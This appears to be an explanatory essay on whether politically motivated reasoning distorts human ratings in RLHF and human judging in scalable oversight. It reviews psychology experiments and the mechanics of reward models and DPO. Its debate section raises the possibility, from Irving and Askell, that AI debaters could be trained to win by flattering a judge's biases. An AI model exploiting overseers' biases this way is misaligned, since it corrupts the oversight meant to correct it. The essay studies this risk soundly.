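# Does identity-protective reasoning corrupt human feedback and oversight on politically charged tasks?

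## What is identity-protective reasoning, and where do human judgments shape AI?

Identity-protective reasoning is the habit of judging evidence partly by how accepting it would affect one's standing in a group. Psychologists and legal scholars developed the idea to explain why people with different politics disagree about matters of fact. It matters for AI because companies train chatbots partly on human judgments. They pay people, usually called raters or annotators, to say which of two answers is better, then adjust the chatbot towards the preferred answers.

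Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a study found about a ban on assault rifles. Answer A correctly reports that the study found no measurable drop in shootings. Answer B says the ban cut shootings sharply, which the study does not show. The rater comparing them supports the ban, as do most of the rater's friends. A answers the question better, but opponents of the ban would love to quote it. The rater notices that A leaves out the study's small sample and that B gives more background, and picks B. The rater has not lied and would probably defend the choice if asked. The case is the same if the study found a large drop and the rater collects rifles.

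The study and the rater are invented, but the type of question is real. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) gives the example of whether letting citizens carry concealed handguns raises or lowers the homicide rate. Democrats and Republicans argue about this fiercely, but it is a complicated empirical question that a person's values cannot answer.

### Motivated reasoning and its identity-protective form

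The idea of motivated reasoning comes from social psychology. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) defined motivation as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular answer. Kunda counted both as motivated reasoning, but Kahan and others reserve the term for reasoning that serves a goal other than accuracy, which is the sense that matters for the rater.

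Kunda argued that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". On this account, a person with a directional goal searches memory for beliefs and rules that would support the wanted conclusion, and tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. If the person can't find the materials for such a case, they give the conclusion up. People don't notice that their search was one-sided, or that they would have remembered different things with a different goal, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda took from earlier work. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than past failures, and then feels that the record supports the hope.

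The rater did something similar with the sample size. A small sample is a real weakness, but the same rater might have overlooked it in a study that reached the opposite conclusion. Kunda's account also suggests that this problem is more likely when both answers are fluent and differ in emphasis or in one sentence of fact. If answer B were gibberish, the rater would struggle to justify preferring it.

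Identity-protective reasoning is motivated reasoning that protects a person's place in a group. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and his colleagues studied it as part of their work on cultural cognition, the hypothesis that people's perceptions of risks and related facts follow their values. The group can be a political party, but cultural cognition researchers often sort people by outlook instead, such as how hierarchical or egalitarian they think society should be. Kahan (2013) writes in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* that when a factual claim becomes associated with membership of such a group, holding the opposite view threatens a person's place in it, and the person unconsciously resists evidence for that view.

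Kahan explains this motive by comparing the harm people suffer from being wrong about a policy with the harm they suffer from disagreeing with their friends. A citizen who is wrong about whether an assault-rifle ban deters mass shootings has one vote and one voice, too little to change the law or anyone's risk of being shot, so the mistake does the citizen next to no harm. But if the citizen's friends treat a belief about the ban as a sign of loyalty, departing from it may make the citizen look stupid or untrustworthy to them. The citizen can then lose friendships and the emotional and material support that comes with them. In the later essay, Kahan calls reasoning of this kind "perfectly rational" under such conditions. It is rational for the individual, but a country in which everyone reasons this way will still have trouble settling what its gun laws do.

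The argument fits a rater less neatly than a citizen. Being wrong has little personal consequence for either, but the rater's friends will never see the rater's choice, so an accurate one carries no social penalty. The motive can therefore affect ratings only if it is a habit that people carry over from public life into a private, paid task. Kahan's theory supposes that social pressure shapes people's general style of reasoning and that they do not weigh the consequences case by case, which makes such a habit possible but does not guarantee it. Unlike a citizen's error, a rater's may also affect many other people by helping to train a system that answers them.

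Identity-protective reasoning is easy to confuse with confirmation bias, the tendency to credit evidence because it agrees with what one already believes. Kahan separates them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The likelihood ratio measures how much better the new evidence fits the hypothesis than the alternative. If the rater starts at odds of 4 to 1 that the ban works, and the study's result is twice as likely if the ban does not work as if it does, the likelihood ratio is 1/2. The rater should then end at 2 to 1, less confident that the ban works but still thinking it probably does. A rater with confirmation bias gives the study hardly any weight because it conflicts with their starting odds, and ends near 4 to 1. An identity-protective rater does the same, but because crediting the study would put them in conflict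 with their group.

Confirmation bias and identity-protective reasoning look alike from the outside, since the group usually shaped the person's starting belief as well. They can be distinguished on a brand-new topic, where a person has no belief to confirm but may quickly sense which side is theirs. An experimenter can also distinguish them by changing what the evidence means for the group while leaving the person's belief as it was. This should change identity-protective reasoning but not confirmation bias. It is harder to show in real data that a divided judgment is an error at all.

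### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Such judgments enter AI mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. People's judgments enter at more points than this summary shows.

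Human judgments shape AI before any rater has seen an answer, when the developer writes the guidelines. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists the decisions that designers face: whom to recruit, how to word the instructions, how to check the ratings, and how to combine ratings that disagree. The wording alone can change the task. Choosing the less accurate answer is a mistake if the question is "Which answer is more accurate?" but not obviously a mistake if it is "Which answer do you prefer?" Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear which of three roles they want raters to play. Raters may be standing in for the designers, and should then answer as the designers would. They may be supplying evidence about a fact or about what the community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.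 A rater's group loyalty spoils evidence about what a study found, but it is much less clear that it spoils a representative's vote, because the representative's outlook is part of what the developer asked for. The designers' own loyalties can also influence the ratings when they check raters against "gold" answers that they wrote themselves.

Next, the rater compares two answers the model gave to the same prompt and picks one. In the simplest version, the developer keeps only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

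The developer then fits the reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way of doing this, which relies on a formula from 1952 known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. Equal scores give 50%.

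Fitting means adjusting the scores until such predictions match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores at 2 and 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if a rater picks A and about 1.31 if a rater picks B. The unexpected choice changes the scores more. If many raters compare this pair, the gap of 1 is stable only when about 73% of them choose A. The formula doesn't include raters' reasons, so a choice of B has the same effect on the scores whether the rater had a sound reason or a political motive.

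In the optimisation step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Humans don't need to look at these answers because the reward model replaces the raters. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from the version they started with. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed partly because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to the text it was trained on.

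Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but an answer's score now depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did.

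Developers also use human judgment during evaluation, when they ask people to compare finished models and use the results to decide what to release or fix. A rater who favoured B during training could favour B's style of answer again, and then the evaluation would not reveal the fault.

RLHF is now one component of this stage of training, which Lambert describes as also including instruction tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The newer method suits tasks where a program can check the answer, so a proof or a piece of code may not need a rater. No such program can check whether a summary of the evidence on gun laws is even-handed, so developers still have to rely on judgment for politically charged answers, among others. Sometimes another AI model makes that judgment using a written rubric, and people's views then enter through the rubric.

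### Judging systems that know more than the judge

The rater in the gun case could have checked the study, but often the work is too long or too technical for the person judging it to do that. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it themselves. The proposed methods are meant to reduce a hard judgment to an easier one that people can make reliably, so they depend heavily on the person making the easier judgment. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists scalable oversight as one of the two leading candidates for training AI agents on loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise.

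Debate is one such method. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to win over a human judge, who picks the one that said the most true and useful things. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". The original rules let both systems defend the same answer, but experimenters usually assign them opposite ones.

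Researchers test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one assigned answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the correct answer half the time, so the judge could not simply trust the expert. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person without the facts also has to deal with a single source that may be wrong.

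Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, saw that the judge might be its weak point. In a section titled "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", they asked what happens if a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The honest opponent may need to rely on premises that both AI systems accept but the judge does not. A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called for research on the problem. They listed in-group bias among the reasons why people's direct answers go wrong, and argued that debate could make the result better or worse. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when somebody points the bias out might reach fair verdicts. But if the judge enjoys hearing the bias confirmed, debaters win by confirming it, and training would make them skilled at doing so. Irving and Askell guessed that there might be a threshold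 of judging ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm, and said they did not know on which side people fall.

Irving and Askell suggested experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge, because AI systems at the time could not hold a real debate in ordinary language. The questions would be ones where the experimenter knows the answer but the false answer is still plausible. They wanted to test, among other things, whether judges with a known bias can set it aside once a debater points it out, or whether debate makes the bias worse. Their examples were racial and gender bias, but the same design would work for party loyalty. They announced that OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this work, and AISI credits their paper as the inspiration for its own list of open problems about human error in training signals.

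### Two separate claims

The idea that identity-protective reasoning corrupts human feedback involves two claims. The first is that raters and judges err in their own group's favour on politically charged questions of fact, and do so because it is their group. The second is that these errors persist through the guidelines, the pooling of many raters, the reward model and the optimisation, and change what the AI system says or what its overseers approve.

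Even if identity-protective reasoning biases people's judgments, that bias may not carry over into AI training or oversight. Raters with opposite loyalties might cancel each other out, for instance, or political prompts might be too rare in the data to matter. A chatbot's political slant doesn't show that its raters were biased, because the slant may come from the guidelines or from the text the chatbot was trained on before any rater saw its answers. Psychologists can test for the bias in people without using AI, but testing whether it carries over requires evidence from the ratings, the models trained on them, and judges' verdicts in oversight experiments.

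## When is a politically divided judgment an error?

Suppose most Democratic raters prefer answer A and most Republican raters prefer answer B. Party predicts the ratings, but whether anyone has made a mistake depends on the question. If a user asked how many people a city's police shot last year, and only A gives the right number, the raters who chose B were wrong. If the user asked whether the city should hire more police, a developer can't look up which answer is right.

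### Facts, values and mixed items

The case that group loyalty corrupts feedback is clearest for factual questions with checkable answers, because a developer can compare the ratings with something other than the raters' opinions. Such questions take care to write. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, built a set for German readers from official statistics and scientific reports on climate, crime and migration. They avoided evaluative and causal wording, and ran pretests to check whether people on the left and right leaned towards the answers meant to suit them. The set includes a true claim that an electric car takes more energy to produce than a car with a combustion engine, and a false claim that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions still rise every year. The correct answers to both suit the German right.

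The rule against causal wording excludes much of what people argue about, such as the effect of concealed handguns on homicide, which nobody can look up in a table. But a rater can still be plainly wrong about what a particular study reported, as in the rifle-ban example.

On a question of value, such as whether the benefits of gun ownership outweigh the harms, a rater who prefers the answer closer to their own politics has made no factual error, and a rater recruited to represent the public has done their job. A rater can still err by applying the developer's stated standard differently to the two sides. If the guidelines tell raters to mark down answers that insult politicians, a rater who penalizes insults to their own party's leader but allows the same insults to the other leader has broken the rule. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*,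 describe a subtler version, in which people compare a politician they dislike with how politicians ought to behave, and one they like with how other politicians actually behave. Either comparison is reasonable on its own, but switching between them according to party is a double standard.

Many rating tasks involve both facts and values. Whether an answer is balanced depends partly on facts, such as whether it left out a major study, and partly on how much room each side deserves. Two raters who agree on the facts can still disagree because one thinks balance means equal space and the other thinks it means space in proportion to the evidence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, make the same point about "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. In both cases the raters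 disagree about what a word means, so the developer should clarify the instructions before attributing the disagreement to bias.

A developer can look for a double standard by swapping the parties in an answer and seeing whether the ratings change. This works only if the swap leaves the answer equally true and fair. The test might work for a description of two parties' slogans, but not for a statement about which party's senators voted for a bill, because the swap would change whether the statement is true.

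### Measuring bias on factual items

For true-or-false items, signal detection theory separates a judge who can't tell true from false from a judge who leans towards one side. Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, applied it to political claims. It needs two proportions: H, the share of true items that a person accepts as true, and F, the share of false items that the person also accepts. Truth sensitivity, d', and the acceptance threshold, c, follow from them:

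d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 0.50, 0.84 for 0.80 and −0.84 for 0.20. Someone who accepts true and false items equally often has a d' of 0 and tells them apart no better than by guessing. A positive c means the person needs a lot of support before accepting a claim, and a negative c means they accept claims readily.

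Take an invented judge who sees as many true items as false ones, some congenial and some uncongenial:

| Claims | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 0.80 | 0.40 | about 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Uncongenial | 0.60 | 0.20 | about 1.1 | +0.29 |

The judge is equally good at telling true from false in both rows, but has a much lower threshold for accepting claims that suit their side. An ordinary accuracy score would not show this. The judge gets 70% of the congenial claims right (80% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones) and 70% of the uncongenial ones. A judge with the same sensitivity and no lean would get about 71%. A developer who screens raters by their overall score on test questions could therefore keep a strongly partisan rater without noticing.

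The lean becomes obvious when the same responses are sorted differently. Stolp and colleagues group items by whether the *correct answer* is congenial, not by whether the claim is. The correct answer is congenial when a congenial claim is true or an uncongenial claim is false. The invented judge gets 80% of those items right, and 60% of the items whose correct answer is uncongenial. Reports of partisan bias can therefore look inconsistent merely because researchers sorted their items differently.

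In four experiments, Gawronski and colleagues showed 2,423 people political claims without naming a source. People could tell true claims from false ones to a considerable extent, but they also had a strong partisan bias. The size of the bias was unrelated to how well they told true claims from false ones overall, so raters who are good at telling them apart are not necessarily unbiased.

However, we can't infer a judge's motive from a shifted threshold. A judge who wants only to be right should accept a claim more readily if most claims of that kind are true. At the invented judge's level of sensitivity, the best threshold for congenial claims is −0.29 if 58% of them are true, and the best threshold for uncongenial claims is +0.29 if 42% of them are true. In the invented test, half of each kind were true, so a judge who expected those percentages would be mistaken about the test, but could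 hold that expectation honestly.

### How an honest reader can look biased

Experimenters often try to isolate the motive with a design called outcome switching. All participants read about a study with the same methods, but some are told it reached one conclusion and others are told it reached the opposite one. If supporters of a policy call the study sound when it favours the policy and flawed when it doesn't, and opponents do the reverse, their politics seems to have determined their judgments, since the methods were the same.

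Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that reversing a study's result changes both how welcome it is and how well it fits what the reader already believes. An honest reader may use that fit to judge the study. They raise the same objection to experiments with party cues, which attach a friendly or hostile party's endorsement to identical information.

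A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a source is either always right or no better than a coin flip, and readers start at even odds between the two. The source reports that a policy failed. One reader was 90% sure that the policy works. For this reader, an always-right source had a 10% chance of reporting failure and a coin flip had a 50% chance, so the probability that the source is reliable falls from 50% to

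0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 17%

Another reader was only 10% sure that the policy works. For this reader an always-right source had a 90% chance of reporting failure, and the probability that it is reliable rises to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 64%

Neither reader cared which answer was true, and if the source had reported success, each would have given the other's figure. Experimenters look for this pattern in outcome switching.

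The same readers look much more alike if the experimenter asks about the policy instead of the source. The confident supporter's belief that the policy works drops from 90% to 75%, and the sceptic's from 10% to about 4%. Both have divided their odds by three, so they give the report equal weight as evidence about the policy, even though they disagree sharply about how good the source is. So although a question such as "How convincing is this study?" is easy to put in a survey, it is a poor way to detect motivated reasoning.

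Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reach a similar conclusion about research on climate opinion. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting a belief or may have had little confidence in climate scientists, and the data fit both explanations. Druckman and McGrath conclude only that researchers have little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning, not that it is rare.

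Their own test of an honest reader seems too strict. It lets the reader's trust in a report depend on other beliefs, such as beliefs about scientists, but not on the belief the report addresses. Trust should depend on that belief, as it does in the calculation above, because a source that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely to be unreliable. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, say that lowering trust in this way can be rational when people are unsure how reliable a source is.

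How much extra scrutiny people may give opposing arguments before it counts as bias is partly a question of values. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two standards. Under the first, people who formed their outlook for good reasons may scrutinise arguments that conflict with it more closely, because those arguments are more likely to be flawed. Under the second, the quality of a study does not depend on whether the reader likes the result. Experiments can show which standard people follow, but not which they ought to follow. Bias is also hard to identify from rating scales, because there is no correct number for the strength of a piece of evidence.

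The stricter standard often makes more sense for collecting feedback. If a thousand like-minded raters all mark down a study because it clashes with a belief they share, the dataset mostly records that belief a thousand times. The reward model never receives the raters' reasons, but they still matter when the developer chooses a remedy. Druckman and McGrath point out that people who distrust a source need evidence they find credible, whereas people who are defending a conclusion need a different goal.

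### What a clean test would need

A clean test must change how welcome a conclusion is without changing how plausible it is, or at least measure the two separately. The simplest step is to ask people what they believe before they see the evidence, instead of inferring it from their party. Bago and colleagues cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans said human activity contributes at least somewhat to global warming, so party predicts belief only roughly.

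Two of the critics, Tappin and Rand, worked on a study of this kind, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). The researchers gave a representative sample of Americans tables of results on five contentious issues. Each table had a right answer. People read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. This is better evidence than switching the outcome alone would give, but the adjustment can err in either direction. If the question about beliefs is crude, some of their influence will still look like party loyalty. But if loyalty produced the beliefs, adjusting for them removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

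Elections help researchers separate what people want from what they expect, because many people want one candidate to win but expect the other to. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) recorded both for 811 people. They changed their forecasts more when new evidence favoured the candidate they wanted than when it favoured the other.

Another approach is to find out how people would rate a study if they didn't know its result. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, compared people who judged a study's quality before learning the result with people who already knew it. Across four experiments with 4,010 participants, people's preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased the ratings of those who knew the result. This fits the critics' point that prior beliefs matter, but also suggests they aren't the whole explanation.

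Experimenters can also design tasks where the unbiased response can be calculated. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an earlier example by Thaler. Participants first give a figure that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message of unknown reliability that the truth is "above" or "below" that figure. Because each participant chose the figure this way, they all start at 50% in the earlier calculation, and neither message should change their trust in the source. Participants still trusted a message more when it pointed in the direction they liked. Few real political claims come in this form, however.

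Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, so they varied its order. An honest reader should end up with the same belief whether they learn which party backs a ballot proposal before or after reading the arguments. A partisan who learns it first may read the arguments differently. They found no such effect when people only evaluated proposals. In a second experiment, they left parties out and assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, the assigned supporters said they would vote for the proposal about 7% more often than the assigned opponents did. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. Raters who score answers are more like the evaluators than the advocates, so these results are mildly reassuring. However, party loyalty could also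 affect judgment in ways that don't depend on order, and a partisan may recognise which side of a proposal they favour without being told who endorses it.

Researchers can also change the goal directly. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment on an American energy law in which some participants expected to have to justify their position on the law, while others expected to have to justify their party affiliation. The first group showed no sign of following party endorsements. But people told to defend their party may express support for it without believing what they say, which a psychologist would want to separate from biased reasoning. Other experimenters avoid the influence of prior beliefs by assigning people to groups at random.

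### Ratings with no stable preference behind them

Raters can also disagree because some of them have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this problem to survey research by Converse in 1964, which found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. They divide the labels used in RLHF into four kinds. A genuine preference stays much the same when the question is repeated later or reworded. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misreading the scale.

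In the PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100 and sometimes scored the same reply more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points. One person gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only unstable ratings, these proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

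Unstable ratings did not cancel out in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the average scores rose and the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but the filtered verdicts are not necessarily the right ones. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

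Raters' ideology explained little or none of their inconsistency, so partisanship doesn't seem to make these ratings unstable. A consistency check also wouldn't catch a partisan rater, because someone who always marks down the other side's answers will give the same answer the same score each time and look like someone with a genuine preference. To find that rater, a developer has to compare how they rate the two sides on items that are otherwise alike.

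## Does group identity distort judgments of fact?

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that rival groups can watch the same event and report different facts. Showing that group loyalty can cause the difference took much longer, because rival groups usually also differ in what they know and expect.

### One game and one protest

In November 1951, Dartmouth's football team played a rough game at unbeaten Princeton, whose star player left injured. In *They Saw a Game* (1954), the psychologists Hastorf and Cantril showed students at both universities the same film of the game and asked them to note every infraction they saw. According to Dartmouth's Rauner Library (2024), the Dartmouth students saw about four infractions by each team, while the Princeton students saw about four by their own team and nearly ten by Dartmouth. One Dartmouth alumnus who watched a copy of the film couldn't see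 the infractions and insisted that parts must be missing.

Nobody established the true number of infractions, so we can't tell which students were wrong. The researchers also couldn't choose who went to which university. The Princeton students probably knew that their star had left the game injured, and may have watched Dartmouth more closely for that reason.

*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) solved part of this problem by changing what the event meant to the viewer. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, 200 American adults acted as jurors in a case about a demonstration that the police had broken up. The police said the protesters had threatened bystanders and blocked the way into a building, which the protesters denied. All the jurors watched the same video. The researchers told half of them that it showed a protest against abortion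 outside a clinic, and the other half that it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the ban on openly gay and lesbian soldiers.

Jurors with opposing outlooks who had heard the same story disagreed sharply about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened people, and jurors who shared an outlook but had heard different stories disagreed too. A later meta-analysis put the overall effect at a correlation of 0.37, where 0 would mean that the match between the cause and the juror's politics made no difference. If half of all verdicts favoured the protesters, this correlation would mean that about 68% of verdicts were favourable when the cause suited the juror and 32% when it didn't.

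This is a large gap, but the footage was ambiguous. In *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan explains that the team cut the video from 90 minutes of film of a real demonstration about a different issue. They picked scenes that would fit either story, and checked that judges and lawyers would believe whichever one they heard. A juror who honestly thought that anti-abortion protesters tend to be aggressive could use that belief to interpret an unclear moment. The random assignment shows that what jurors were told about the protesters' cause changed what they reported seeing, but not whether loyalty or expectation produced the change.

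### Fifty-one experiments

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 experiments with 18,815 American participants. In each experiment, participants evaluated information that either suited or challenged their politics but was otherwise nearly identical. Some judged the methods of a study on whether the death penalty deters murder, where only the results differed between versions. Others judged a welfare policy supposedly backed by either Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

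People favoured the congenial version, with an average correlation of 0.245. Using the same conversion as before, this means about 62% of judgments of congenial information were favourable, compared with 38% for uncongenial information. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The average is a poor guide to any particular task. Correlations in the individual experiments ranged from 0.001 to 0.696, and Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect could lie between about zero and 0.49, depending on the study. They tested whether the topic, the type of sample or the way researchers varied the information explained these differences, but found no clear pattern. The average may also be somewhat too high. The two largest correlations came from experiments with 79 and 48 people, and the nine unpublished studies averaged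 0.139, compared with 0.266 for the published ones. However, a separate check for missing small studies found no sign of publication bias, and some experiments with over a thousand people found correlations of about 0.3.

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, rejected the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argued that the original researchers had chosen topics and procedures for other purposes, and that these choices tended to hide differences between the two groups. They also denied that the experiments had measured irrational bias, since a sensible person evaluates new information in light of their existing beliefs. In their view, it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard for accuracy or consistency.

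In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues responded to the charge that the researchers hand-picked the issues. They pointed out that the experiments covered many of the main disputes in American politics, including gun control, abortion, immigration and taxes. Most of the original researchers were not comparing the two sides, so they had little reason to choose topics that would make both look equally biased. A fair comparison also needs topics on which both sides have something to defend. This seems a good answer, although nobody can show that the list represents politics as a whole.

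Their answer on rationality is weaker. They included only experiments that asked people to judge the quality or acceptability of the information, and excluded those that asked only what people believed afterwards. They argued that prior beliefs should affect what people conclude but not how they judge the information, because no evidence could ever correct people who judged it *only* by whether it fitted their beliefs. That is true, but as the critics of outcome switching point out, an honest reader who is unsure how reliable a source is can still use the fit as one clue among several.

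Ditto and colleagues also compared their experiments with studies of prejudice, in which people give the same essay a lower mark when they think a woman wrote it. The comparison is only partly apt, because the author's sex is not evidence of the quality of an essay the marker can read, whereas a surprising result can be a good reason to suspect a flaw in a study. Their stronger evidence came from earlier experiments in which researchers had equated people's prior beliefs and still found motivated reasoning.

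Baron and Jost's demand for a standard of accuracy is the part of their criticism most useful for AI feedback. Many of the 51 experiments asked whether people approved of a policy or a politician's conduct, and such questions have no correct answer. The correlation of 0.245 therefore measures favouritism in a broad sense, not how often party loyalty leads people to get a fact wrong.

### Is one side more rigid?

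*An adversarial collaboration* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) reports a test designed jointly by researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals. Some had argued in print that conservatives are more rigid, some that both sides are about equally rigid, and others that people at the two extremes are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, but the only one they all accepted was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. A colleague who had not taken a side in print did all the data analysis.

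In two preregistered studies, a total of 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence for them, and rated them again. The researchers had used a separate group of 2,012 people to pick statements and sources that were fair to both sides. The statements came in matched pairs, and each participant saw one statement from each pair. For example, the statement that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents was paired with the statement that state economies do better under Republican governors.

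In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, the averages were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views moved slightly less, by at most about 1.5 points per standard deviation of extremity. Bowes and colleagues concluded that broad claims about a strong link between ideology and belief updating are probably unwarranted. A developer therefore has little reason to think that raters recruited from one party would be unbiased.

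The study does not measure partisan bias, however, because its averages combine statements that suited the participant with statements that didn't. Two groups could change their beliefs by the same amount on average even if both changed them more when the evidence favored their own side. A larger change is also not always wiser, because the evidence in the first study could be as brief as a sentence saying that research at a named university had found the statement to be true. A person who barely reacted may have wanted more evidence.

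### Team Spain and Team Greece

Gawronski and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties in their 2023 experiments, which found strong partisan bias in judgments of whether political claims were true. Each judgment had a correct answer, and because participants saw no source, distrust of the source could not explain the result. But Democrats and Republicans still had different knowledge before the experiment. Someone who follows news about scandals in the other party can reasonably find another one plausible.

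The 2023 results gave some support to this more innocent explanation. Partisan bias was greater among people who were more confident in their judgments, and Gawronski told PsyPost that the differences seemed to come from overconfidence and people's failure to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Such people could be trying to get the answer right but trusting one-sided information too much.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, separated loyalty from knowledge by giving people a new identity at random. They ran two experiments with 1,411 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the procedure. Participants took what Hubeny called a "phony personality test" that supposedly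 showed which group they belonged to, but the researchers had assigned them at random to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some flattered Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others flattered Greece.

To see why the random assignment matters, suppose that 60% of Americans would accept the Nobel claim if they had no team. Some of them know the answer and others guess from a general impression of the two countries. A random draw puts about the same number of each kind of person on both teams, so about 60% of each team should accept the claim if the team means nothing to them. If 65% of Team Spain and 55% of Team Greece accept it, and the same happens across many statements, prior knowledge can't explain the gap. (These percentages are invented.)

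Hubeny and colleagues found that people had a lower acceptance threshold for statements that suited their assigned team than for statements that suited the other team, although the teams did not differ in prior knowledge. Members of Team Spain, for example, were more willing to call pro-Spain statements true, whether or not they were. If being on the team had only made people think harder about Spain, we would expect higher truth sensitivity, meaning that they would get better at telling true statements about Spain from false ones.

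This is the best evidence so far that belonging to a group can by itself bias a judgment of fact. People apparently favour their side even without a social penalty for disagreeing with it. Members of Team Spain had no teammates to disappoint and nothing to lose by admitting that Greece had done better at something. This answers a doubt about whether the theory applies to raters, whose friends never see their ratings. Kahan explains identity-protective reasoning by the social penalty for disagreeing with one's friends. Team Spain's members were also doing a paid task alone at a computer, much as raters do.

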